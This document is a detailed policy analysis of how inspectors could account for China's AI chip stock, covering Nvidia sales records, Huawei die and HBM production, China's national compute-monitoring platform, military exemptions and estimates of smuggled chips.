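Analysts have to infer most sales from financial reports. Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI hardware, estimates how much came from each model, and divides by estimated prices. It then checks the result against Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025. If the assumed price of an H20 were 5 per cent too high, the method would miss about 75,000 chips. These amount to only 11,000 H100e, but they could serve a lot of users.

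Nvidia's ledger would replace these inferences with a count of chips and a list of first buyers. It would help most with the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide and accounts for most of the uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate of legal imports. Sales of the H20, A800 and H800 are easier to estimate because Nvidia made those chips for China. The ledger would not show what happened to chips after the first sale, so inspectors would also need the records of distributors and server makers.

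Chinese chip designers' records would help even more, because domestic production is the larger source of error. ChinaTalk attributes its wide range for domestic production mainly to uncertainty about how many H100e each Chinese chip is worth, and only partly to uncertainty about the number of chips. Recording chips by model would remove the uncertainty about what each chip is worth. Several of the designers plan to go public, and their prospectuses should reveal some sales in any case.

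If access to the books cut the error to 1 per cent on legal imports and 2 per cent on domestic production, the combined uncertainty would drop from 284,000 H100e to about 19,000, or from ten clusters to less than one. These error rates are guesses, but reasonable for audited companies. The remaining uncertainty would still be slightly above the permissible 14,500, but a few spot checks might make up the difference.

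The books would give almost no information about smuggled imports or scrapped chips. The error in the estimate of smuggled imports alone is equivalent to about 20 clusters, and nobody has published a figure for scrapped chips. If 2 per cent of the stock had burnt out, the loss would be 36,000 H100e, more than a whole cluster. China could attribute a gap of that size to chips that failed years ago, and no certificate would exist to prove or disprove it. The parties could agree to accept no undocumented losses, but then an honest owner who had thrown away broken chips would appear to be cheating.

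### Chips made in China

Chips made in China provide about half of the country's computing power, according to ChinaTalk's figures, and they are the hardest to audit. They don't pass through customs, and the American government cannot demand their makers' records as it could demand Nvidia's.

An Ascend chip has parts from several factories. A foundry prints the processors on silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into pieces called dies. A memory maker stacks memory chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor. A packaging plant joins the dies and the HBM into a package. An Ascend 910C contains two dies and eight stacks of HBM. Inspectors could count dies, stacks or finished packages, and each count has its own problems.

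#### Dies

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC in violation of export controls. Huawei did so through a front company, according to Epoch AI. These dies don't appear in the output of Chinese foundries, or in imports of accelerators, since a die is only a component. TSMC recorded them as sales to a different customer. An auditor who relied on any one of those records would have missed enough dies for over a million 910Cs.

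Some of the dies are also unaccounted for. Patel and colleagues put shipments at 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. These chips contain roughly 2.0 to 2.2 million dies. The TSMC dies exceed that by 700,000 to 900,000, not counting any from SMIC, China's leading foundry. Some of the surplus probably failed in packaging, and the rest is probably in storage. If all the surplus dies worked, Huawei could use them to make 910Cs totaling 270,000 to 350,000 H100e, enough for nine to twelve hidden clusters. An inventory would therefore have to include loose dies as well as finished accelerators.

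Counting wafers at SMIC would not show how many accelerators it makes, because the same production lines also make phone processors. Patel and colleagues calculate that SMIC could produce more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity. Inspectors would have to know what was printed on each wafer.

Confusing dies with chips can also double an estimate. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* relayed a plan to produce 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies across all models in 2026. The 910Cs would use 1.2 million of those dies, at two dies each. Mistaking the 1.6 million dies for finished 910Cs would credit Huawei with 1.2 million H100e, twice what the dies could provide.

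#### Memory

Memory looked like a better basis for the count because it was the scarcest part. Patel and colleagues estimated that China had acquired 13 million foreign HBM stacks, including 7 million from Samsung in the month between the announcement and enforcement of American controls. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. They expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for another 250,000 to 300,000 chips. They predicted that Huawei would be unable to make even 1 million Ascends in 2026 as foreign supplies ran out.

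Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million in 2026, with the following mix.

| Chip | Units | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

Half of these chips apparently contain no HBM. Huawei designed the 950PR for the part of serving a model that depends least on fast memory, so the chip could use cheaper, more plentiful memory. An inspector who estimated Huawei's maximum output by counting HBM stacks would have missed 750,000 accelerators, or about 380,000 H100e. Any estimate of maximum output based on one scarce component may fail in the same way when engineers find a substitute.

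Even for chips that use HBM, the estimate depends on assumptions that only Huawei could confirm. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent of the foreign stockpile went to Huawei and that 80 per cent of packages worked. If Huawei received 90 per cent of the stockpile, it could make another 130,000 910Cs, equivalent to 100,000 H100e. Huawei could also hide chips by understating its yield. At an 80 per cent yield, it would have to start 1.1 million H100e of chips to finish 880,000. If it declared a 77 per cent yield, it could hide 33,000 H100e a year among the supposed rejects, unless inspectors also counted the rejects and watched them being destroyed.

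#### Factories and smaller designers

Finished packages are the simplest thing to count if inspectors know every packaging plant and agree on a date for the count. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites an estimate by the bank JP Morgan that an Ascend takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished chip. At the 2026 rate of production, that would leave nearly 600,000 H100e of unfinished chips in the factories at any time. Epoch AI's model uses a delay of five months, which would leave about 370,000. The account would need a separate line for unfinished chips, because otherwise a state could keep finished chips out of the count by calling them unfinished.

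The list of factories is also growing. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei is building its own foundries and that its network of related shell companies is expanding. Missing a factory would be worse than missing a warehouse, because the factory's uncounted output would add to the error every year.

Huawei's nine smaller competitors on ChinaTalk's list had shipped about 1.2 million accelerators, nearly as many as Huawei. Their chips are weaker and total only 204,000 H100e, but that is still enough for seven clusters. Alibaba's T-Head is the largest of the nine with 470,000 chips, followed by Baidu's Kunlunxin with 200,000. Both parent companies run their own data centres, so some chips may go from designer to user without an ordinary sale. ChinaTalk left out at least two more designers, Tsingmicro and Sunrise, because it could not find their specifications or order numbers, though each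 has shipped at least 10,000 chips. Epoch AI expects the smaller firms to take a growing share of Chinese HBM, so auditors could not concentrate on Huawei for long.

### Should inspectors track chips or data centres?

Scher and Thiergart give three reasons for tracking chips, though they would monitor data centres too.

They first argue that inspectors cannot count on finding the data centres that matter. Advances in distributed training, which splits a run between distant sites, could let twenty centres with 5,000 chips each do the work of one with 100,000. A determined state would pay for this even if it made the run 30 per cent more expensive. A centre with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts in 2023. Counting chips has an advantage here, because 29,000 missing H100e leave the same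 gap in the count whether they are in one building or six.

This advantage exists only if the account is accurate enough to show the gap. With today's public data, ten clusters could fall within the margin of error. Going by the ratio at the VNET campus, a single cluster of 29,000 H100e built from Ascend 910Cs would need over 50 megawatts and would be hard to hide from satellites. Scher and Thiergart accept that looking for data centres may work if only those with more than 50,000 chips matter. For clusters in one place, searching for buildings is therefore the better tool until inspectors get access to company books. The account is more valuable against a state willing to spread its chips across many sites.

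They also argue that a rule about data centres covers too much. More than 80 per cent of data-centre electricity goes to work other than AI, and a duty to declare every site above 5 megawatts would expose classified government networks that contain no accelerators. This is a good objection to inspecting data centres in general, but a weak one to a largest-cluster declaration, which applies only to sites with AI chips. An inventory would reveal more about sensitive sites, since it would include any accelerators owned by an intelligence agency or a weapons laboratory.

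The third argument is that chips come from a narrow supply chain. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories able to make leading AI chips, few enough to monitor. The argument works well for Nvidia's chips, most of which come from TSMC, but less well for China, which is building a second supply chain with its own foundries, memory makers and packaging plants, all controlled by the state that inspectors would be checking. Huawei's 2.9 million dies also show that a company can get large quantities through the narrowest point in the chain when nobody checks who the real customer is. Continuous monitoring would make this harder for new chips, but it cannot recover records for old ones.

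### The cost in secrets and time

Counting chips would not expose models, data or code, and neither would visiting a declared cluster. But an inventory would show inspectors how many chips every Chinese laboratory and start-up holds, and they would want Huawei's yields, SMIC's wafer allocation and CXMT's memory output to verify it.

Beijing has an obvious reason to refuse, because Washington could use the same numbers to see where its export controls hurt most. Patel and colleagues used their estimates of memory supply to argue for sanctions on CXMT, and exact figures would strengthen such arguments. China would probably want a promise that inspectors would not pass production data to the officials who write export rules, or a freeze on new controls while the agreement lasted. A neutral body could hold the data and report only whether the account balanced, but the United States would then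 have to trust its calculations.

An inventory would also take longer to set up than a list of campuses. Scher and Thiergart think a registry of owners and locations could be ready in under a year, while the MIRI draft allows two years to find the smallest clusters it covers. Chips that report their own location would reduce the need for visits, but Scher and Thiergart expect developing a version secure against a government to take at least two years. They think engineers could fit existing chips with a secure add-on sooner, after one or two years of development and about another year of production and installation. Installing the add-on requires physical access to each chip, so inspectors would already have to know where the chips were.

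An easier option is to track only new chips and wait for the old ones to wear out. Epoch AI projects that Huawei could make about 1 million H100e a year by 2028 using Chinese HBM. At that rate, tracked chips would take nearly three years to exceed the 2.7 million H100e already in China. Accelerators in constant use typically last only a few years, so most of the untracked stock would eventually wear out, but a state planning to cheat could store some of its chips unused.

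## Private and military clusters inside China

The National Data Administration (NDA) coordinates China's national computing network and monitors it through a trial platform at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. American negotiators would want to know how much of China's compute this platform covers and whose it leaves out.

### How much the platform covers

Published figures for the share of China's AI compute connected to the platform range from 59 to 72 per cent. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that the platform had connected 1.37 million of the country's 1.88 million petaFLOP/s by the end of March, or about 72 per cent. Xinhua's *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (高 and 向, 2026) quoted an NDA official who gave figures of 1.45 million out of 2.45 million for the end of July, which is 59 per cent. But on 1 August, Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing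 Network Construction* (2026) still put the share at about 70 per cent.

The NDA's earlier figures explain the difference. For the end of 2025, *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (高, 2025) gives the monitored capacity, and *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (高, 2026) gives the national total. *已有140万PFLOPS智能算力接入全国一体化算力网试验验证平台*, by the People's Daily reporter 王 (2026), gives both for late July.

| Date | National total (million petaFLOP/s) | Monitored | Share | Not monitored |
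|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1.59 | 0.86 | 54% | 0.73 |
| End of March 2026 | 1.88 | 1.37 | 73% | 0.51 |
| Late July 2026 | 2.40 | 1.40 | 58% | 1.00 |
| End of July 2026 | 2.45 | 1.45 | 59% | 1.00 |

Both shares were right when the NDA calculated them. From March to July, China added 570,000 petaFLOP/s but the platform gained only 80,000, so the platform's share fell. The "70 per cent" is almost certainly the March figure, which journalists went on using. In June, *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026) gave 72 per cent as the current share. In September, 人民日报's *超六成算力纳入监测，一体化算力网如何建？* (2026) gave it as over 60 per cent, so the share may have risen slightly since July. The July figure of 59 per cent is the latest for which the NDA has published both the platform's capacity and the national total.

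The NDA measures these totals at 16-bit precision, which confirms the higher conversion of about 1.6 million H100e for the end of 2025. The July total is 2.45 million H100e, of which the platform was not monitoring about 1 million, enough for 34 clusters of 29,000 H100e each.

Officials include that million in the national total, so Beijing knows about it. Most of it is in official computing regions rather than remote provinces. According to 高 and 向, more than 85 per cent of the national total is in eight official "hub" regions and three zones where planners develop computing and electricity supply together. Even if every monitored chip were in those places, they would still contain at least 630,000 H100e that the platform does not monitor. Wang and Wu report that the platform covers the hubs' ten "clusters", but in Chinese planning a "cluster" is a district of data centres, and some buildings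 in a covered district may not send data.

The industry ministry's own total was 2.19 million petaFLOP/s in June, according to 经济参考报's *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (2026), and 2.59 million at the end of September, according to 新华网's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026). Linear interpolation gives 2.32 million for the end of July, 130,000 less than the NDA's figure. The two agencies' totals may therefore differ by more than four frontier-scale clusters, even though neither agency has a reason to deceive the other.

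The ministry also has its own monitoring system, the China Computing Platform. In September, *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (林, 2026) reported that platforms in all 31 provincial-level regions were joining the system, up from ten a year earlier. The article lists unclear resource totals among the problems that had held back China's computing sector. It gives no figure for the share of compute the ministry can now monitor.

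Monitoring also covers much more compute than scheduling, in which the platform chooses a computing centre and sends it a job. At the end of 2025, the NDA's platform could schedule 96,000 petaFLOP/s, about a ninth of what it monitored. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure, 110,000 petaFLOP/s, from the NDA's annual report. Monitoring is enough for a declaration, but scheduled jobs are better evidence because a chip must exist and work to complete one. A monitored chip might exist only in its operator's report.

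### What operators report

Pengcheng Laboratory's staff told Wang and Wu that the platform shows where compute is, how heavily loaded it is and how much of it is in use. The published figures are national totals, which don't show whether the platform receives a record for each chip. Some local systems do receive such records. The interface rules for Xiamen's municipal platform, 厦门市算力调度服务平台 (2025), set out what each computing centre must send every day.

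| Information | Which standard needs it | Xiamen's daily reports |
|---|---|---|
| Chip model and number | Both | One entry per accelerator, with brand and model |
| Serial number | Complete inventory | An ID for each card, not necessarily the maker's |
| Location | Both | A server ID and the name of a "resource pool" |
| Owner | Both | No separate field |
| User | Largest-cluster declaration | Customer's name, company code and industry |
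| Network links | Largest-cluster declaration | None; the pool is the nearest substitute |
| IT power | Largest-cluster declaration | None |
| Workload | Neither | Each customer's chip use, hour by hour |

If the national platform held records like these, officials could produce most of a largest-cluster declaration by adding up the cards in each pool and attaching an address and a power reading. An inventory would need more work, because inspectors could not match a card to Huawei's sales records without the maker's serial number, and they might not notice if two centres reported the same card under different IDs. The format also has no field for numerical precision, and when a card's speed is a range, the operator enters the highest value.

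The records would reveal more about workloads than either standard requires. If one customer kept several thousand accelerators busy day and night for three months, an analyst would suspect a large training run. A draft standard from a Guangxi trade association, 广西电子商务企业联合会's *算力监控平台建设技术规范* (2026), goes further and would require operators to collect the type and duration of each task. The draft is weak evidence of national practice, as its cover bears the English title of a medical standard. Beijing would certainly want to remove information about customers and workloads before showing such records to a foreign government.

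The data in the operators' reports also comes from the operators themselves. In Xiamen, a centre encrypts its data and adds a digital signature, so the city can check who sent the report and whether anyone altered it on the way, but not whether the centre left out a hall of servers. An American inspector who received the national records would have the government's copy of what companies chose to report, and would still need to visit the centres.

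### Which private clusters report

Public reports do not name the computing centres connected to the NDA's platform, so outsiders cannot tell whether the platform covers the training clusters of Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent or model developers such as DeepSeek. Three of the five large sites Epoch AI has identified, at Horinger, Wuhu and Zhangbei, are in districts the platform covers, but their operators may not be sending data to it.

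The clearest case of a connected frontier-scale cluster is the national supercomputing network's state-backed node in Zhengzhou, built by Sugon. People's Daily reports that the node now has 100,000 domestic accelerators and has joined the national scheduling system. It had 60,000 in April. If each of the 100,000 is at least as fast as an Ascend 910B, the node has at least 34,000 H100e, which is above a threshold of 29,000. 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026) reports that more than 20 organisations that schedule computing jobs also joined the NDA's platform in August, but does not name them.

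Official plans suggest that clusters for a company's own use will be the last to connect. The industry ministry's interconnection plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, aims to link the "public" computing resources of China's leading computing companies by 2026, and nearly all public compute to a common standard by 2028. "Public" here presumably means compute that outside customers can rent. Xiamen's rules likewise allow only one type of resource pool, "public". This focus makes sense because the network is meant to find customers for idle chips. A developer training its next model has none to offer, so the clusters that matter most to a foreign government are the least useful to the network.

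Beijing could still make their owners report, because it already surveys them. In early 2025, 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市经济信息化委关于开展 2024 年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025) passed on an instruction from the industry ministry to register, one by one, all computing centres with more than 100 standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts. Going by the power use of the VNET campus, those 250 kilowatts would run about 180 Ascend 910Cs, or 140 H100e. China's registration threshold is therefore about 200 times lower than a frontier threshold of 29,000 H100e, and low enough to cover the clusters of 290 H100e that matter under a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

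Three central bodies, including the NDA and the industry ministry, ordered a second survey for 31 March 2025. The Shanghai version, 上海市经济和信息化委员会 (2025), went to telecom operators, computing infrastructure companies and cloud providers. They had to report the number of chips and the share made in China for each site in operation, under construction or planned. Companies could not normally change their answers, and the city promised to trace errors and hold people responsible. Surveys like these could supply much of the information for a Chinese declaration, even for centres that never connect to the platform.

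Officials can also check the answers. 中国电子报 (2026) reported that the industry ministry had added computing facilities to its energy inspections, alongside steelworks and oil refineries, and wanted inspectors to cover these industries in full during 2026 and 2027. Inspectors will be checking energy efficiency, but the same electricity readings could expose a company that had declared only half its chips. The ministry is also assigning standard identifiers to compute through a network of regional and industry nodes. The technical plan, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, includes a gateway that would use the identifiers to collect live data from the hardware and the applications running on it.

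China may find it harder to pass the survey results to Washington than to collect them. *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (国家数据局, 2025), the NDA's rules for a survey of data resources, quotes the relevant articles of China's Statistics Law. Companies must answer truthfully, completely and on time, but nobody may disclose data that would identify a respondent or use it for anything except statistics. If the compute surveys fall under this law, China could publish national totals from them but could not hand over an entry for "Alibaba, Zhangbei". To do that, it would have to change the law or collect the same facts again under a law written for the agreement.

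Collecting them again would be easy for a short list. The NDA's annual report counted 42 clusters of 10,000 or more accelerators at the end of 2025, as 高 reported in June. Many would fall below a threshold of 29,000 H100e, because 10,000 Ascend 910Cs are equivalent to only 7,700 H100e and 10,000 H20s to 1,500. Officials could check the 42, add any clusters opened since, and send forms to a few dozen operators. If none of Epoch AI's five sites was connected to the platform in July, listing those five alone could account for up to a third of the compute it was missing.

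Small owners would account for most of the work of an inventory. If a tenth of China's 2.45 million H100e were in laboratories, hospitals and start-ups with 100 H100e each, there would be 2,450 such owners, more than twice the 1,129 facilities that the NDA's platform monitored at the end of 2025. Most would be too small for the ministry's registration rule, so officials would have to find them first. With updates every 90 days, as in the MIRI draft agreement, they would file nearly 10,000 reports a year. An inventory would still have to include them, because together they would hold enough chips for eight frontier-scale clusters.

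### What is known about military compute

Nobody has published a credible estimate of how many accelerators the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has. The million unmonitored H100e can't serve as one, because those chips are part of the civilian total. Clusters that the PLA owns are probably missing from that total, since the surveys behind such totals go to companies rather than army units. Subtracting the official total for the end of 2025 from ChinaTalk's 1.8 million H100e leaves about 200,000, but this isn't a reliable estimate of the PLA's chips either, because ChinaTalk's figure could easily be wrong by more than that.

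Most of the public evidence comes from procurement notices, which researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have studied in several reports. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts, drawn from about 66,000 procurement records from 2020, and estimated that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. At about $31,000 per H100e, the price implied by the MIRI draft, that would buy roughly 51,000 H100e, not enough for two frontier-scale clusters. The military was also buying drones, software and sensors with that money, so its accelerator purchases must have been much smaller. But the estimate predates ChatGPT, and the budget has probably grown since.

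Few AI chips appear in the public purchase records of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In *Silicon Twist* (2022), Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu could identify only 97 in the records for 2020, nearly all designed by American companies. Baptista (2024), in *China's military and government acquire Nvidia chips despite US ban* for Reuters, reported that a PLA unit in Wuxi had sought three A100s and, a few months later, one H100. Orders of this size would suit a research group but are thousands of times too small for a frontier training run.

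The PLA may have large clusters that do not appear in public procurement notices. Classified contracts are not published, and many public notices describe a finished system, such as an image-recognition tool, without listing the chips inside. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) uses a larger and newer sample of 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. It found universities and young private companies among the suppliers, as well as the state defence groups. If a supplier trains a model for the PLA on its own servers, the PLA has used that compute without buying any chips.

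Military compute in China is hard to separate from civilian compute. The National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the PLA, built the Tianhe-2 supercomputer, but it is in a civilian centre in Guangzhou that serves scientists and companies. If an agreement exempted all hardware "used for military purposes", a cloud company could take a whole campus off China's list by signing one contract with the army. Negotiators could prevent this by exempting only buildings that the armed forces own and no one else uses.

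### What an exemption does to each standard

Neither government is likely to open its military computing centres to the other, so any early agreement would probably exempt them. China would leave its exempt clusters out of a largest-cluster declaration, and the United States could not tell from the list how many the PLA had, if any. If American analysts found an undeclared campus on satellite images, Chinese officials could say it was military, and the agreement would give the Americans no right to check.

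An inventory would limit how many chips an exemption could hide, because exempt chips are still either made in China or imported. ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports and domestic production total 1,364,000 H100e. If civilian owners declared 1,304,000 of these, the PLA's holdings and any chips hidden elsewhere would total about 60,000.

How useful that limit is depends on access to the same company books that an inventory needs anyway. Access to the books might reduce the uncertainty to 19,000 H100e, in which case the true figure is probably between 41,000 and 79,000. Today's public estimates have an uncertainty of 284,000, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 344,000, the equivalent of nearly twelve frontier-scale clusters. Smuggled chips would widen the range further.

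Subtraction also cannot separate the army's chips from those of a secret civilian project. That would require a report from the PLA, and the least revealing kind would be a count of its accelerators by model, without locations, units or uses. If the PLA reported 35,000 H100e in the example, 25,000 would be left to explain. But China could just as easily report 60,000 and leave none unexplained.

A ceiling on the number of exempt chips would limit this kind of padding. It would have to be low enough that Washington could tolerate all of them being in one cluster training a frontier model. For a notice rule at 10^26 FLOP, a ceiling somewhat below 29,000 H100e might be low enough, provided that the PLA doesn't already have more than that. A cap at 10^24 FLOP would need a ceiling below 290 H100e, which would make the exemption almost useless. The Pentagon might object to a ceiling before the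 PLA did, because the United States would have to keep to it too.

Count-only reporting would be more convincing if China committed itself to particular chips in advance. The PLA could combine each chip's serial number with a secret random number, run the result through a one-way function, and give inspectors the list of outputs. The inspectors could count the entries but could not recover the serial numbers. If they later found an accelerator at an undeclared site and China said it belonged to the PLA, China would have to reveal that chip's random number so the inspectors could repeat the calculation and check whether the output was on the list. China could not relabel a civilian chip as military after inspectors found it, although it could still base some of the original entries on false serial numbers.

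Under a largest-cluster declaration, China could report, for example, two exempt clusters totalling 70,000 H100e. The United States would have no account of China's total chip stock to check this against. A limited inspection of a suspected site would be more useful, and older arms control treaties offer models for one. Chinese escorts could cover the equipment and keep inspectors away from screens and network cables while the inspectors measured the electricity entering the building. An H100 needs about 1.2 kilowatts in a working data centre, so a site drawing 28 megawatts could run at most about 23,000 of them, which is below a threshold of 29,000. Inspectors would have to base the calculation on the most efficient chip China might have, because newer accelerators do more arithmetic per kilowatt.

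If the reading were higher, the inspectors could ask to check the chip labels in a few racks, as they would at a declared site. The visit would confirm the location of a military computing centre. The PLA might accept that for a large campus that already appears in satellite images, and insist on giving only a count for everything else.

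## Smuggled chips

Nobody has a complete record of smuggled chips, whereas China's military could at least count its own accelerators. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips totalled 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of the compute inside China, enough for 22 clusters of 29,000 H100e. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up more than half of the compute there.

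### How analysts estimate the total

Smugglers have to divert chips from the legal market abroad and sell them in China. Epoch AI therefore made two estimates, one from cases of diversion and one from the Chinese resale market.

The diversion estimate starts from indictments and news investigations. The alleged cases for 2024 and 2025 add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for nearly 90 per cent of that computing power. In one, American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, according to Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026). Epoch AI counts this case as 141,000 H100e. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company where Nvidia could not find about 50,000 chips, or 111,000 H100e. The rest of the method is a discount for chips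 that never reached China and an increase for cases nobody has discovered:

smuggled compute = reported diversions × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling that becomes known

Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. Taking the midpoint of each range and applying the 80 per cent accuracy it assumes for the reports leaves about 153,000 H100e. The final estimate then depends on the detection rate.

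| Share of smuggling that becomes known | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 H100e |
| 25% | 610,000 H100e |
| 60% | 255,000 H100e |
| 80% | 190,000 H100e |

Epoch AI's simulation varies all the inputs at once and gives a median of 530,000 H100e, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. It assumes a median detection rate of about 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent in the main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a footnote. Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips, so Epoch AI drew on estimates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It chose a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

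The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Midpoints of 75 sellers and 1,600 chips give 120,000 chips, while the two low figures give fewer than 8,000 and the two high ones give 1.8 million. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through sellers whom journalists could find, which raises the midpoint total to 146,000. Over both years, the median estimate is about 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

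Epoch AI then averages the two results, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. Averaging narrows the range, which is justified if the two estimates' errors are unrelated. But both estimates rely on some of the same news reports, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

### Other estimates and later evidence

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk added its own estimate for 2025 to reach its total of 452,000 H100e. The table gives medians and 90 per cent ranges from Epoch AI's comparison.

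| Year | Estimate | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1,289,000) |

The estimates differ more on computing power than on the number of chips. Epoch AI assumes about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models, such as the B200, which is roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100. ChinaTalk assumes more H100s.

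The agreement between the three estimates of chip numbers is weak evidence that they are right, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on the CNAS method. All three are also sensitive to new cases. The Super Micro charges alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave a 50% chance that a concerted effort would smuggle in more than 12,500 chips in 2024, and 12,500 is less than a tenth of their later estimate.

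Trade statistics provide a separate check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was spent on servers like those in the Super Micro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100e. Some of the difference may not reflect smuggled chips, because importers often record where goods were made while exporters record where they went next, and not every server contains accelerators.

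Two seizures in Malaysia total about $25 million, less than 1 per cent of the trade gap. Customs officers seized 72 server units worth 16.7 million Singapore dollars in June, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), and Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) covers the other seizure, in October. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, used trade data and other open records to identify 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in all.

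Two later reports would push Epoch AI's estimate in opposite directions. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, writes that Nvidia now says it has identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips after visiting more warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling, but two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. If none of Megaspeed's chips went to China, the rough calculation above falls from 610,000 H100e to about 435,000. But Grunewald also cites a report in The Information that a single network of Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China, in shipments worth at least $7.5 billion. That is about half of the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's central estimate. It is not publicly known how many of them were also among Megaspeed's purchases.

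### What a gap in the account would mean

According to ChinaTalk's figures, China has legally bought or made 1,364,000 H100e. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e gives an expected stock of 2,024,000. If China declared only the chips it bought legally or made, 660,000 H100e would be unaccounted for. Private companies might hold these chips without having told Beijing, or Beijing might know about them and be using them in a secret project. Some might not be in China. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia. The gap would be the same in each case, so American officials could not infer from it who had the chips or whether the Chinese state had lied.

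An inventory could match US estimates and still be incomplete. If the United States assumed 290,000 H100e of smuggled chips and China declared that amount, but the true figure were 660,000, the inventory would omit 370,000 H100e, enough for almost 13 frontier-scale clusters.

Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed had the same problem on a small scale. Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia could not at first find 37 per cent of them. The missing chips might have been in China or in a warehouse that the auditors had not yet visited. An inspectorate would face the same uncertainty across a whole country, with less access to the sites than Nvidia had.

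Keeping a separate account for each chip model would confine the uncertainty about smuggling to the models that are smuggled. Chinese buyers had no legal way to import an H100 or a B200 during the period covered by these estimates, so the legal-import entry for those models would be zero and all the uncertainty would be in the smuggling entry. A shortfall in Ascend chips would still show up, and China could not attribute it to smuggling. Legal and smuggled imports are harder to separate for models that could be imported legally only at certain times. An A100 in Shanghai may have arrived legally before October 2022 or illegally afterwards, and an H200 may have come under the licences that Washington began to allow in December 2025.

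Inspectors could also try to estimate the number of smuggled chips by subtracting every Nvidia chip located elsewhere from Nvidia's total production. The count would have to be very accurate. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is about 3 per cent of the world's computing stock, which implies a world total of roughly 22 million H100e. An error of 0.1 per cent in accounting for that total would be 22,000 H100e, most of a frontier-scale cluster.

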